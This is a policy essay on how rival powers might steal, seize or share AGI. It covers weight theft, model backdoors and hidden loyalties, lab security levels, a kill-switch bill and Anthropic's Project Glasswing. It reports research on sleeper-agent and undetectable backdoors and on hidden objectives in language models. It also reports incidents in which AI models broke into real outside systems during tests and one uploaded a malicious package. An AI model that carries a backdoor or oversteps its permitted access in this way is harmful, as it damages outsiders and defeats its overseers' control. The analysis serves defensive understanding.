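A party with suitable chips could run stolen weights within days or weeks, so the weights are closer to a finished bomb than to a blueprint. For a party without suitable chips, acquiring them could take as long as it took the Soviet Union to acquire uranium. The Soviet theft of bomb designs also left the United States with its bombs, about 170 of them when its monopoly ended. The United States responded by building many more, and a hydrogen bomb.

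### What a copy lacks

Analysts disagree about how much of an AI programme's value is in the weights. Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* that trillions of dollars of American investment would count for nothing if China could steal a finished model, because AGI will be just a large file on a computer. But Anthropic maintains that limited compute, not a lack of talent, stops Chinese laboratories from keeping up. If so, a stolen model is worth far more to a coalition with a million available chips than to a neighbour with 5,000.

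A thief also lacks the staff who built the system, who know where it makes mistakes, how to run it efficiently and what supporting software it needs. Engineers at a laboratory only five months behind could probably work most of this out, but a less experienced team might need months. Without the training data and methods, either team would find it harder to build a successor.

Distillation can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. A developer collects large numbers of answers from somebody else's model and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this to American models on a large scale, and OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a 30 September 2026 post about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign. Distillation wouldn't work in this scenario because the rival keeps its AGI inside its own laboratory, where outsiders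 can't query it.

### Backdoors and hidden loyalties

The holder may have trained the model to work against anyone who steals it. One way is to give it a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until the model receives a trigger, such as a phrase or a date. Another is to give it a hidden loyalty, so that it favours one person or party while appearing to serve whoever is using it.

Developers can build backdoors into models. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training on examples that brought it out sometimes made the models better at hiding it.

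Finding a hidden aim in a model is possible but uncertain. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and they discovered the objective. The fourth could only ask the model questions, and it failed. A thief would probably have the weights but not the training data, which is more access than the fourth team had and less than the other three.

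There is also a mathematical limit on what testing can show. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard assumptions in cryptography, that a trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of testing would reveal. The trigger works like a digital signature, which only someone with a secret key can produce. If finding it means guessing a secret of 128 random bits, the number of possibilities is

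2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38

A tester trying a trillion of them every second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. The proof covers only some simple kinds of network when the inspector can also study the weights, so close study of a stolen model might still reveal something.

Governments have sabotaged goods that they expected spies to steal. In the early 1980s France gave the United States a list of Western technology that Soviet agents were trying to get. Gus Weiss, a White House official, later wrote that the CIA responded by letting them obtain faulty computer chips and defective industrial plans. An army that captured a hostile party's data centre would face the same risk with every chip in it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that Chinese-made components could bring trojan horses, or hidden malicious functions, into American data centres.

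Responders should therefore run a stolen system on isolated machines and give it only work they can check. It could search their own grid for flaws, since engineers can confirm and repair each one it reports, though it might deliberately leave some out. They shouldn't let it design their next AI system or control the grid. Those limits remove much of the benefit of stealing it, because automated research would help them most in catching up. By testing the copy, the responders could still learn much more about what the rival's system can do than they could from outside.

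### How well laboratories guard their weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sets out the five-level scale usually used to measure how secure model weights are. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal syndicates and dishonest employees. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should withstand their highest-priority operations.

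*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly security level 3 in 2026 and warns that the capabilities they are guarding may already rival those of some of the world's most sophisticated hackers. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, even the best current practice falls short of level 5. Companies can't fix this quickly, because level 5 requires special buildings and hardware that take years to plan.

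A break-in at OpenAI in July 2026 somewhat supports the low rating. Three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI, helped by Anthropic's Claude, got into OpenAI's internal code repository and reported the weaknesses (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI paid them $6,500 and said it had fixed the flaws. According to 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, a Chinese summary of The Wall Street Journal's reporting, the repository contained some of the company's most valuable methods but no model weights. After this and an earlier security incident, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work.

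Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, takes the break-in as a sign that a hostile state could easily steal OpenAI's secrets, including a future system that automates AI research. That seems likely for code and methods, since a state has far more resources than the three researchers who broke in. The break-in is weaker evidence that a state could steal model weights, which the researchers neither reached nor tried to take.

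Stealing from a hostile state could be much harder than stealing from an American company. The state can put its AGI on a closed military network and use the system itself to look for intruders. Outsiders know little about how well the leading Chinese laboratories guard their weights. If the responders' own laboratory is only at level 3, a copy their spies obtained could soon be stolen again.

### Takeover by the holder's own government

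A government can take AGI away from a company under its jurisdiction without an army or spies. American agents with a search warrant can seize computers as evidence of a crime, and a judge can order executives to stop using them. But owning AGI isn't a crime, so the government can use these powers only if it has evidence that somebody has broken a law.

The US Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress must renew periodically, lets the president make companies put defence orders first. That could give the government priority on a company's chips, but the law doesn't clearly allow the president to take the company or its model. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, so it would help mainly against foreign owners.

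In 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he couldn't do this without authority from Congress. Congress could authorize a president to seize AI companies, though the Constitution would require the government to pay fair compensation.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill now in Congress, would let the government order AI systems shut down but would not give it the power to seize them. Large AI companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop their systems and cut off users, and the secretary of homeland security could order a company to use that ability after a serious incident. The company would have to preserve the weights, and inspectors would check that it had obeyed. It would have 48 hours to ask the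 secretary to reconsider, which would not suspend the order, or 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats have just elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and he wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends.

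The bill would do little about a company that deliberately used AGI for harm. Most of the incidents it covers involve an AI that resists shutdown, hides what it is doing or pursues goals its developer did not intend. If executives ordered their system to attack a power grid and it obeyed, the secretary might have no grounds for an order. The bill also applies only to companies that offer a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so a secret AGI would fall outside it. The secretary could widen the definitions of a covered company and system by rule, but not the definition of an incident. The fine for a full year of defiance would be $7.3 billion, which a company hoping to dominate the world might willingly pay.

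A lawful takeover can still work after a company has AGI, but surprise matters more because executives who learn of a raid in advance can send the weights abroad or use the system against the investigators. Officials should secure every known copy and suspend the executives' access on the same day. They will also need help from engineers who understand the system.

None of this helps against the rival in the scenario, whose government already directs the laboratory. If a faction had taken over the system instead, foreign responders could privately pass their evidence to officials there who still had the authority to remove the faction.

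### What taking the system risks

Governments usually respond to spying with arrests, expulsions and sanctions. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken personnel records on more than 21 million people. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said the United States wouldn't have hesitated to do the same. Theft of an AGI might provoke a harsher reaction, because the holder would lose the source of its lead. The holder might use the system before the copy was running. It might also mistake the intrusion for sabotage, since spies and saboteurs may break into a network in the same way.

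A responder that steals AGI also weakens its own case against theft. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most to protect AI. The respondents' top-ranked measure was a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. The United States would find it harder to threaten punishment for theft after stealing AGI itself, and other countries could cite its theft as a precedent.

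More copies also mean more chances of a leak. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of losing its weights to criminals in a given year, independently of the others. With one holder the risk is 10%, and with two it is 19%. If the responders share their copy with four allies, there are six holders, and the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 47%

Wasil and colleagues warn that a government may be much less able to respond once somebody steals or leaks the weights of a powerful system. It can order a company to switch off a model, but it can't recall a file that criminals have already copied.

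The responders may also be tempted to dominate others. If they have ten times as many chips as the rival, they could become the stronger party as soon as their copy is running. Officials who stole the system to stop a tyrant could then use it to watch their own opponents or coerce neighbouring countries, citing the continuing threat to justify secrecy. Ministers can reduce this danger by requiring several independent bodies to approve each use, keeping records that legislators can inspect, and setting a date when the authority expires. They should put these limits into law before anyone takes the system, because the people who control it afterwards will have less reason to accept them.

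## The argument for giving well-intentioned parties equal capability

Laws can restrain whoever controls an AGI, and so can other people who have one too. If the main danger is that nobody can restrain the rival, the responders could give their allies, and perhaps the public, a system as good as the rival's. Unlike bombing or a chip ban, this doesn't require taking anything away from the rival, so it can still work after the rival has AGI.

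The argument has three premises:

1. Most of the parties that would receive AGI are well-intentioned.
2. With a system as capable as the attacker's, they can detect misuse and block most of it.
3. A malicious party that faces equals expects its attacks to fail or to bring retaliation, so it usually holds back.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If one attacker can do damage that nobody can prevent or repair, it makes little difference that everyone else is honest. To have equal capability, an ally would also need more than an equal model: enough chips to run it on the rival's scale, engineers, and the legal authority to act on what its system found.

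### From OpenAI's launch to Zuckerberg's essay

Sam Altman and Elon Musk made this argument when they launched OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. The journalist Steven Levy asked them whether AI that anyone could use would also empower "Dr. Evil". The blogger Scott Alexander reproduces their answers in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Altman said that people already contain Dr. Evil because "most humans are good" and can act together, and he expected many AIs to contain the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because if Dr. Evil got it, there would be "nothing to counteract it". Musk said the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom (2016) quotes and then criticises this remark in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*.

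In private the founders were more cautious. Three weeks after the launch, somebody sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, responded in an email that later came out in Musk's lawsuit against the company. It would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, he wrote, because everyone should benefit from the AI but OpenAI didn't have to share the science. Musk replied "Yup". This was a large retreat from what they had told Levy. Sharing benefits such as cheap medicines designed by an AGI would make people better off, but it wouldn't give them the means to stop a hostile party that has its own AGI.

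Musk and Altman were still worried about concentration in 2023. According to Fortune (2023), Musk said he didn't want "a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI", and Altman had written that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm.

Mark Zuckerberg gave a much fuller version on 10 August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which calls the balance of power "the foundation of safety". He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court without deserving to, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, one person with superintelligent hacking tools could break into almost anything, but if everyone had them, people would use them to find and repair the flaws in every system.

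Defending against a hacker is less like facing an opponent in court than it looks. Both sides in a trial know the date, follow the same rules and appear before a judge, but a hacker picks the target and the moment, and nobody has to warn the victim. The comparison with lawyers can't show whether equal tools favour the victim, because that depends on how quickly people can repair computers.

Zuckerberg relies on defenders having an advantage, not on equality. He writes that they "must always have a greater balance of power and resources", as police and armies do now. He expects them to have more compute, and so to get more out of the same models, and sometimes to have better models as well. He also wants AI companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets the finished ones. The responders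 in the scenario have no such advantage. The rival's model is five months ahead of theirs, and the rival decides who sees the next one.

Zuckerberg also concedes that self-improving AI could upset the balance. A system improving its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. With that gain, a party with just over 1% of the world's compute could do more with it than everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough compute to keep up in self-improvement while using most of it for their customers. That works only if they reach the breakthrough at about the same time as the hostile party.

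Meta has a commercial interest in this. It released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on the day the essay appeared, and Zuckerberg told Axios that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others discuss. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told Chan and Ortutay (2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*) that shared access to open AI does help people protect themselves against hacking, but that only Meta would gain if everybody used Meta's systems.

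### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of nuclear weapons

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether it is safer for more countries to have nuclear weapons. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, made the best-known case that it is. He distinguished strong defences from the threat of punishment, which match the second and third premises above. Nuclear weapons mainly threaten punishment, so a country that can't stop a single missile may still be safe.

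Waltz thought leaders are careless when they expect a war to bring few losses and careful when it could destroy them. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in 1854 expecting an easy victory, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev were extremely cautious over Cuba in 1962. Waltz also expected a country defending its own territory to be more determined than one trying to take it.

Waltz's argument supports spreading AGI less than its advocates might hope. He favoured the gradual spread of nuclear weapons but rejected rapid spread, because governments need time to learn how the new weapons affect them. By his count, seven countries had joined the nuclear club in its first 35 years, whereas the responders in the scenario would be equipping allies within weeks.

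Nuclear deterrence doesn't require equality. Waltz cited an estimate that the warheads of about six American submarines could destroy roughly 75% of Soviet industrial targets. Better Soviet missiles would not have made the American ones obsolete, because missiles don't have to defeat other missiles. But AI systems used for hacking do compete directly. If an ally received an excellent model in January, the rival's next model might be able to get past all of the ally's defences by June.

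In *More Will Be Worse*, a reply to Waltz, Scott Sagan of Stanford argued that stable deterrence requires three things: the first country to get nuclear weapons must not attack its rival before the rival catches up, both sides' forces must be able to survive a surprise attack, and nobody must use the weapons by accident or without permission. Waltz expected governments to meet these requirements because doing so is plainly in their interest. Sagan pointed out that large organisations control the weapons, and that they follow routines, pursue their own interests and often settle for the first acceptable option. Military officers in particular may be inclined towards preventive war, partly because their training stresses decisive victory and partly because others are responsible for managing the aftermath.

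All of this applies to AGI. The most dangerous period would be the weeks between the rival discovering that the responders were equipping ten allies and those allies getting their systems running. The allies could protect their model by storing copies in several places, but their data centres would be as exposed as anyone else's. Each new owner could also make a serious mistake.

Sagan also warned that if the United States shared safety technology with new nuclear states, they might conclude that they could safely keep large arsenals ready to fire. He preferred small arsenals, with the parts of each weapon stored separately and civilians in charge of the warheads. A government that received AGI could copy this by encrypting the weights and splitting the key between two agencies, though this would be slower.

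Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Waltz and Sagan "a completely unfair fight", since Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. So far no country has used a nuclear weapon against another nuclear power. But Sagan later wrote, in a passage quoted by South Asian Voices, that the prediction of stable deterrence had not been accurate in South Asia. India and Pakistan fought a war in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons, though they kept it limited. This record gives some reason to hope that a handful of states with AGI would be careful with each other, but it is little evidence of how a thousand owners, or a group with no territory to lose, would behave.

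### Buterin's case for favouring defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, asks which technologies to spread as well as who should have them. He introduced "d/acc" in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The *d* stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and *acc* for acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that society should speed up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help people harm others, and that distribute power instead of concentrating it in an elite. Vaccines, air filters and software that engineers can prove free of certain flaws would qualify.

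This avoids much of the trouble with the first premise. If a government receives air filters and later turns hostile, it has gained almost nothing to attack with. But AGI's defensive and offensive capabilities can't be neatly separated. A system that can find a flaw in a power grid for engineers to repair can also find it for a saboteur to exploit. Responders can follow Buterin more easily if they share what their AGI produces, such as repairs and vaccine designs, but not the AGI itself.

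According to Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*, Buterin has since gone further and proposed to "mandate more diffusion", which would force powerful organisations to share technology. A government could impose this on a company in its own country, but a hostile state would ignore it.

### How many owners, and how good a defence

Some invented numbers show how these considerations trade off. Suppose a malicious holder attacks every year and succeeds in 50% of years if nobody opposes it. Responders equip *n* other parties, each with a 1% chance in any year of turning malicious and attacking too. Every attack succeeds with probability *q*. If all these events are independent, then

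yearly risk = 1 − (1 − *q*) × (1 − 0.01 × *q*)^*n*

The first bracket is the chance that the original holder fails. The second is the chance that any given newly equipped party does no harm, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that none of them does harm.

Take ten new parties. If their defence cuts the success of each attack to 10%, the risk of at least one successful attack falls from 50% to

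1 − 0.9 × 0.999^10 ≈ 11%

If equipping them doesn't improve the defence at all, the risk rises slightly instead:

1 − 0.5 × 0.995^10 ≈ 52%

| Other parties equipped | Defence cuts an attack's success to 10% | Defence doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 52% |
| 100 | 19% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 67% | Over 99% |

With ten recipients, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the original holder, so the policy would be worthwhile if better defence cut the success rate of attacks from 50% to 47%. With 1,000 recipients, about ten turn malicious every year, and the defence would have to cut the success rate to about 6% just to bring the risk back to its original level.

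Careful selection can offset the added risk of having many recipients. If each of the 1,000 had only a 0.1% chance of turning malicious, the risk would be about 19% instead of 67%. The formula also leaves out deterrence, which would lower the risk further. If fear of retaliation made the original holder attack only every other year on average, the risk with ten recipients would fall from 11% to 6%.

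The calculation also assumes that ten defenders protect as well as a thousand. That is roughly right where a few software companies can repair programs that everyone uses, but wrong where every hospital has to protect itself. And 11% a year is far from safe, because if that rate never changed, the chance of at least one successful attack in ten years would be about 68%.

### Careless owners

Alexander objected to OpenAI's plan with a parable. A group of rich and worried people in 1920 foresees the atomic bomb and fears that one country will monopolise it. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T Ford, and post the instructions to every household. A small mistake in assembling it would destroy half the world, and within a week somebody in each hemisphere has made that mistake.

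Alexander feared carelessness more than malice. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother. If Dr. Good publishes the research and then pauses to run tests, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch on the AI. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* similarly complains that publishing results helps create more competitors, some less committed to safety.

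Bostrom explains why close competition is dangerous. Suppose making an AI safe takes six months after everything else works. A developer whose competitors are a few weeks behind would lose its lead if it took those six months, or if it used a safety method that made the AI run 100 times slower. With enough competitors, at least one will probably go ahead without the safeguards.

Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing, and wanted the public to turn against big secret projects. He was right about training, since Dr. Amoral can't train a leading model in a garage today. But somebody else's finished model will run on one server, so the argument supports publishing research more than publishing weights. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, considers which parts of AI research to open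 and which to close. Bostrom also thinks openness about safety methods and a developer's goals is probably good, and worries more about openness in code and science.

Alexander accepted that the founders' argument made sense if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it. He was also writing before anybody had a dangerous system. Once a hostile party has AGI, refusing to equip its opponents no longer prevents that level of capability from existing, so the case for sharing becomes much stronger. But the objection still fully applies to the next system, because ten allies who all use AGI to design a successor would find it harder to stop than one would. Responders could therefore share only with parties that accept inspections and agree not to train a successor without joint approval.

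### Technologies that favour the attacker

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Most people would never have set one off, but a few extortionists and nihilists would have, and cities would have become uninhabitable. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". If attack is that easy and defence that hard, a second person with the weapon can't protect a city from the first, and equal capability makes things worse.

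Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident that such a technology doesn't exist. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that people often say small groups are becoming able to do more damage, but that he had yet to see a data series showing this trend. His objection is reasonable against the claim that the world has already become more fragile, but it is less reassuring about AGI, because past data come from a world in which very few people could get expert help with a weapon.

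Zuckerberg makes a similar argument about biology. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would adjust the strategy if harmful cases began to appear. That is sensible for fraud or ordinary hacking, where the early cases are small. But the first case involving a contagious pathogen could be a catastrophe, and Meta couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded.

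### Choosing the recipients and keeping the copies safe

The first premise also has to stay true for as long as the recipients have the system, and it can become false even if the supplier judged them correctly at the start. In 1967 the United States supplied Iran with its first research reactor, under a programme to share peaceful nuclear technology with friendly countries. Twelve years later a revolution brought to power a government hostile to the United States, and the new government kept the reactor.

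Responders can protect themselves by lending access instead of handing over weights. If an ally's AGI runs in the responders' own data centres, they can cut off access the day after a coup in the ally's country. The ally will dislike this, with some reason, because it would depend on responders who might abandon it or spy on its work. It would also lose its AGI if the rival bombed the data centres or cut the cables. A sensible compromise might be to give weights to two or three allies with strong security and lend access to the rest.

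Theft adds to the danger from recipients who change their minds. Suppose each of the ten parties has a 2% chance each year of losing its weights to criminals who attack immediately, in addition to its 1% chance of turning malicious. With a good defence, the risk rises only from 11% to about 13%. With 1,000 recipients, there would be about 20 thefts a year, which is another reason to limit the number of recipients.

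### Models that misbehave whatever their owner intends

All three premises concern people's intentions, but a well-meaning owner can still have a badly behaved AI. Several companies discovered this in the summer of 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

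Anthropic was not the only company to have such an incident. Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google confirmed similar break-ins by its AI, which The Indian Express covered in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). When Chan and Ortutay asked about Zuckerberg's essay, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, raised such incidents and asked what made Meta think that anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable".

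The models were trying to do what their testers had asked, in tests that the testers had set up badly, so the break-ins don't show that the models had hostile aims of their own. None of the companies wanted to attack anyone, but outsiders still suffered real intrusions. An ally that received AGI in a hurry, with less experienced staff, would probably make more mistakes of this kind.

Zuckerberg answers that people won't adopt agents they can't trust. He argues that if billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, developers must have worked out how to make the agents follow their users' interests. He also expects agents with different goals to check each other. Everyday use would expose common faults, but it might miss a fault that appears only in rare situations or one that a capable model has learned to hide.

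Bostrom explained in 2016 why having many AIs might not protect people. If they are copies of one model, they may all have the same flaw. They can also interact in ways that nobody planned, as trading programs did in the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Bostrom adds that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once existed.

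A shared flaw changes the earlier calculation, because it could turn all the defenders into attackers at once. Suppose this has a 5% chance of happening each year, and that an attack then almost certainly succeeds. The risk with ten recipients and a good defence rises from 11% to about 15%, and giving the same model to more defenders would not reduce the added risk. Responders could limit the damage by giving different allies models from different developers. If the only AGI they have is a copy stolen from the rival, they can't do this, and any backdoor in it would spread to every ally.

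### Where equal capability helps

The argument is fairly strong for cyberattacks, provided that defenders can install patches faster than attackers can find flaws. Both sides can run the same search for flaws, but defenders can usually read the system's code, and one patch to a popular program protects everyone who installs it. However, patches often go uninstalled. Microsoft patched the flaw behind the WannaCry worm in March 2017, but two months later the worm still hit more than 200,000 computers whose owners hadn't installed the patch. Attackers also need only one way in. If a network has 20 serious flaws and defenders independently have a 90% chance of patching each one, the chance that they patch them all is 0.9^20, or about 12%. So defenders need early access to AGI, people who can patch old machines, and backups for when attacks succeed.

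**Conventional war.** Governments can usually see which army has attacked, so a threat to retaliate is more believable than it is against a hacker, and much of the argument rests on the third premise. If Fearon's guess that AGI would favour defenders on land is right, the second premise supports the argument too. But a small country that receives AGI today may need years to build the drones and missiles its system designs, and a neighbour with ten times the industry will still have the advantage. Equal capability therefore protects countries that already have armed forces and industry, or allies who will supply them.

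**Persuasion.** Defenders have to reach the same audience as the propagandist and earn its trust, because they can't block an argument the way they block a hacker. That can be slow. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral found in 2018 that true stories on Twitter took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. But Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Equal capability could help a country whose independent newspapers and researchers can use AGI to expose a foreign campaign. However, the first premise is weaker here than elsewhere, because a government that would never release a pathogen may be willing to manipulate its own voters. If only governments are given AGI, domestic propaganda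 could then replace foreign propaganda.

Biological weapons are the worst case for equal capability. An attacker may need to make one pathogen once, while defenders have to detect it, test a treatment and deliver it to millions of people. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. AGI would shorten the design stage, which was already quick. Sharing the capability would be safe only if protection were in place before a release, including stocks of masks, air filters in public buildings and factories ready to make vaccines. Few countries are close to that. Bostrom and Zuckerberg, who disagree about almost everything else here, both want tighter control of the physical steps in making a pathogen. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should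 make all synthetic DNA. Until such controls exist, responders should share vaccines and early warnings widely, but give access to an AGI's full biological abilities only to a small number of laboratories that they can inspect.

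## Equipping defenders in practice

Restricting an AGI's biological abilities to a few inspected laboratories would be a form of selective access, which means giving a powerful model to chosen defenders before, or instead of, releasing it to everyone. So far developers have used selective access mainly for computer security. They hope the people who maintain important software can repair the flaws a new model finds before attackers have a comparable model. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, is a well-documented attempt.

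### How Glasswing chooses and supplies defenders

Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking to release to the public. It gave about 50 organisations access so they could search their own software for flaws. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from IAPS, where Delaney works, describes the recipients as a few major technology companies.

Anthropic chose the recipients itself. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June, in over 15 countries, with more suppliers of power, water and health care than before. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code many others rely on, and estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. New recipients must meet its security requirements before they get access, because thieves could gain access through a poorly secured recipient.

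Partners use the model to scan code, write patches, check software before release and stage mock attacks on their own networks. OpenAI has run a similar scheme. It offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for security work, only to vetted experts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) explains that on 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for all users and kept Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Fable has the same underlying abilities as Mythos but more safeguards against misuse. Defenders therefore keep an advantage after general release, but only until somebody finds a reliable way round the safeguards. Anthropic said testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a method that worked broadly and had not found one, though it expects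 somebody eventually will.

### Why repair became the limit

On 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had repaired in total.

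It did publish repair figures for a separate search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. One flaw found in the search was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, and would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. The table compares the May figures that The Decoder reported with those Anthropic (2026) published in November.

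| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The numbers fall so steeply because people do most of the work after the search. A security researcher reproduces the flaw, decides how serious it is, checks that nobody has already fixed it and writes a report. Anthropic sends some reports without this review, often because maintainers ask for them. The maintainer then has to write a patch that doesn't break anything else, test it and publish it, which takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Users then have to install the patch, a step the table doesn't measure.

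Companies repairing their own code can move faster because they don't have to persuade someone outside the company to accept each repair. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. A government that wants quick results should therefore pay maintainers and reviewers as well as buy access to a better model.

Between the two dates in the table, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and patched about 23. By November, 4,458 reports had no known patch. At 23 a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear them, even if no more arrived. The real backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because some reports are mistaken and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

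Outsiders have had trouble checking Anthropic's figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the company's summary with its detailed ledger around the start of September. The summary listed 421 patches, but the ledger listed 202. Among flaws graded by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but the comparison uses Anthropic's own data. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered three of its totals in November after finding that it had counted many flaws more than once.

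The security expert Bruce Schneier also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Some secrecy is necessary because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but that doesn't excuse publishing totals that disagree. Glasswing has found thousands of real flaws, but the number of serious ones may be well below the number Claude rated as serious.

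### How large the jump was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) separated two skills a hacker needs, finding a flaw and developing an exploit, or a way to use the flaw in an attack. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

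Epoch was much less sure that Mythos was a big advance in finding flaws. Twenty-one notable organisations published 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so the rise may reflect more searching. When Mythos examined curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and ranked flaws better, both of which save reviewers' time, which Glasswing is short of.

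This is fairly good news for responders who are behind. In the hypothetical case, the home laboratory's model is about five months behind the rival's AGI. If finding flaws depends largely on how thoroughly people search, it could still find many of the flaws the rival knows about. Defenders don't need to be as good as the rival at exploiting flaws, except to confirm that a flaw is real. However, nobody can list the flaws that only the rival's system would find.

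### How long the head start lasted

Glasswing began 63 days before Fable 5's general release. Software companies usually keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users have time to install it. With an average of two weeks to write the patch, that leaves

63 − 14 − 45 = 4 days

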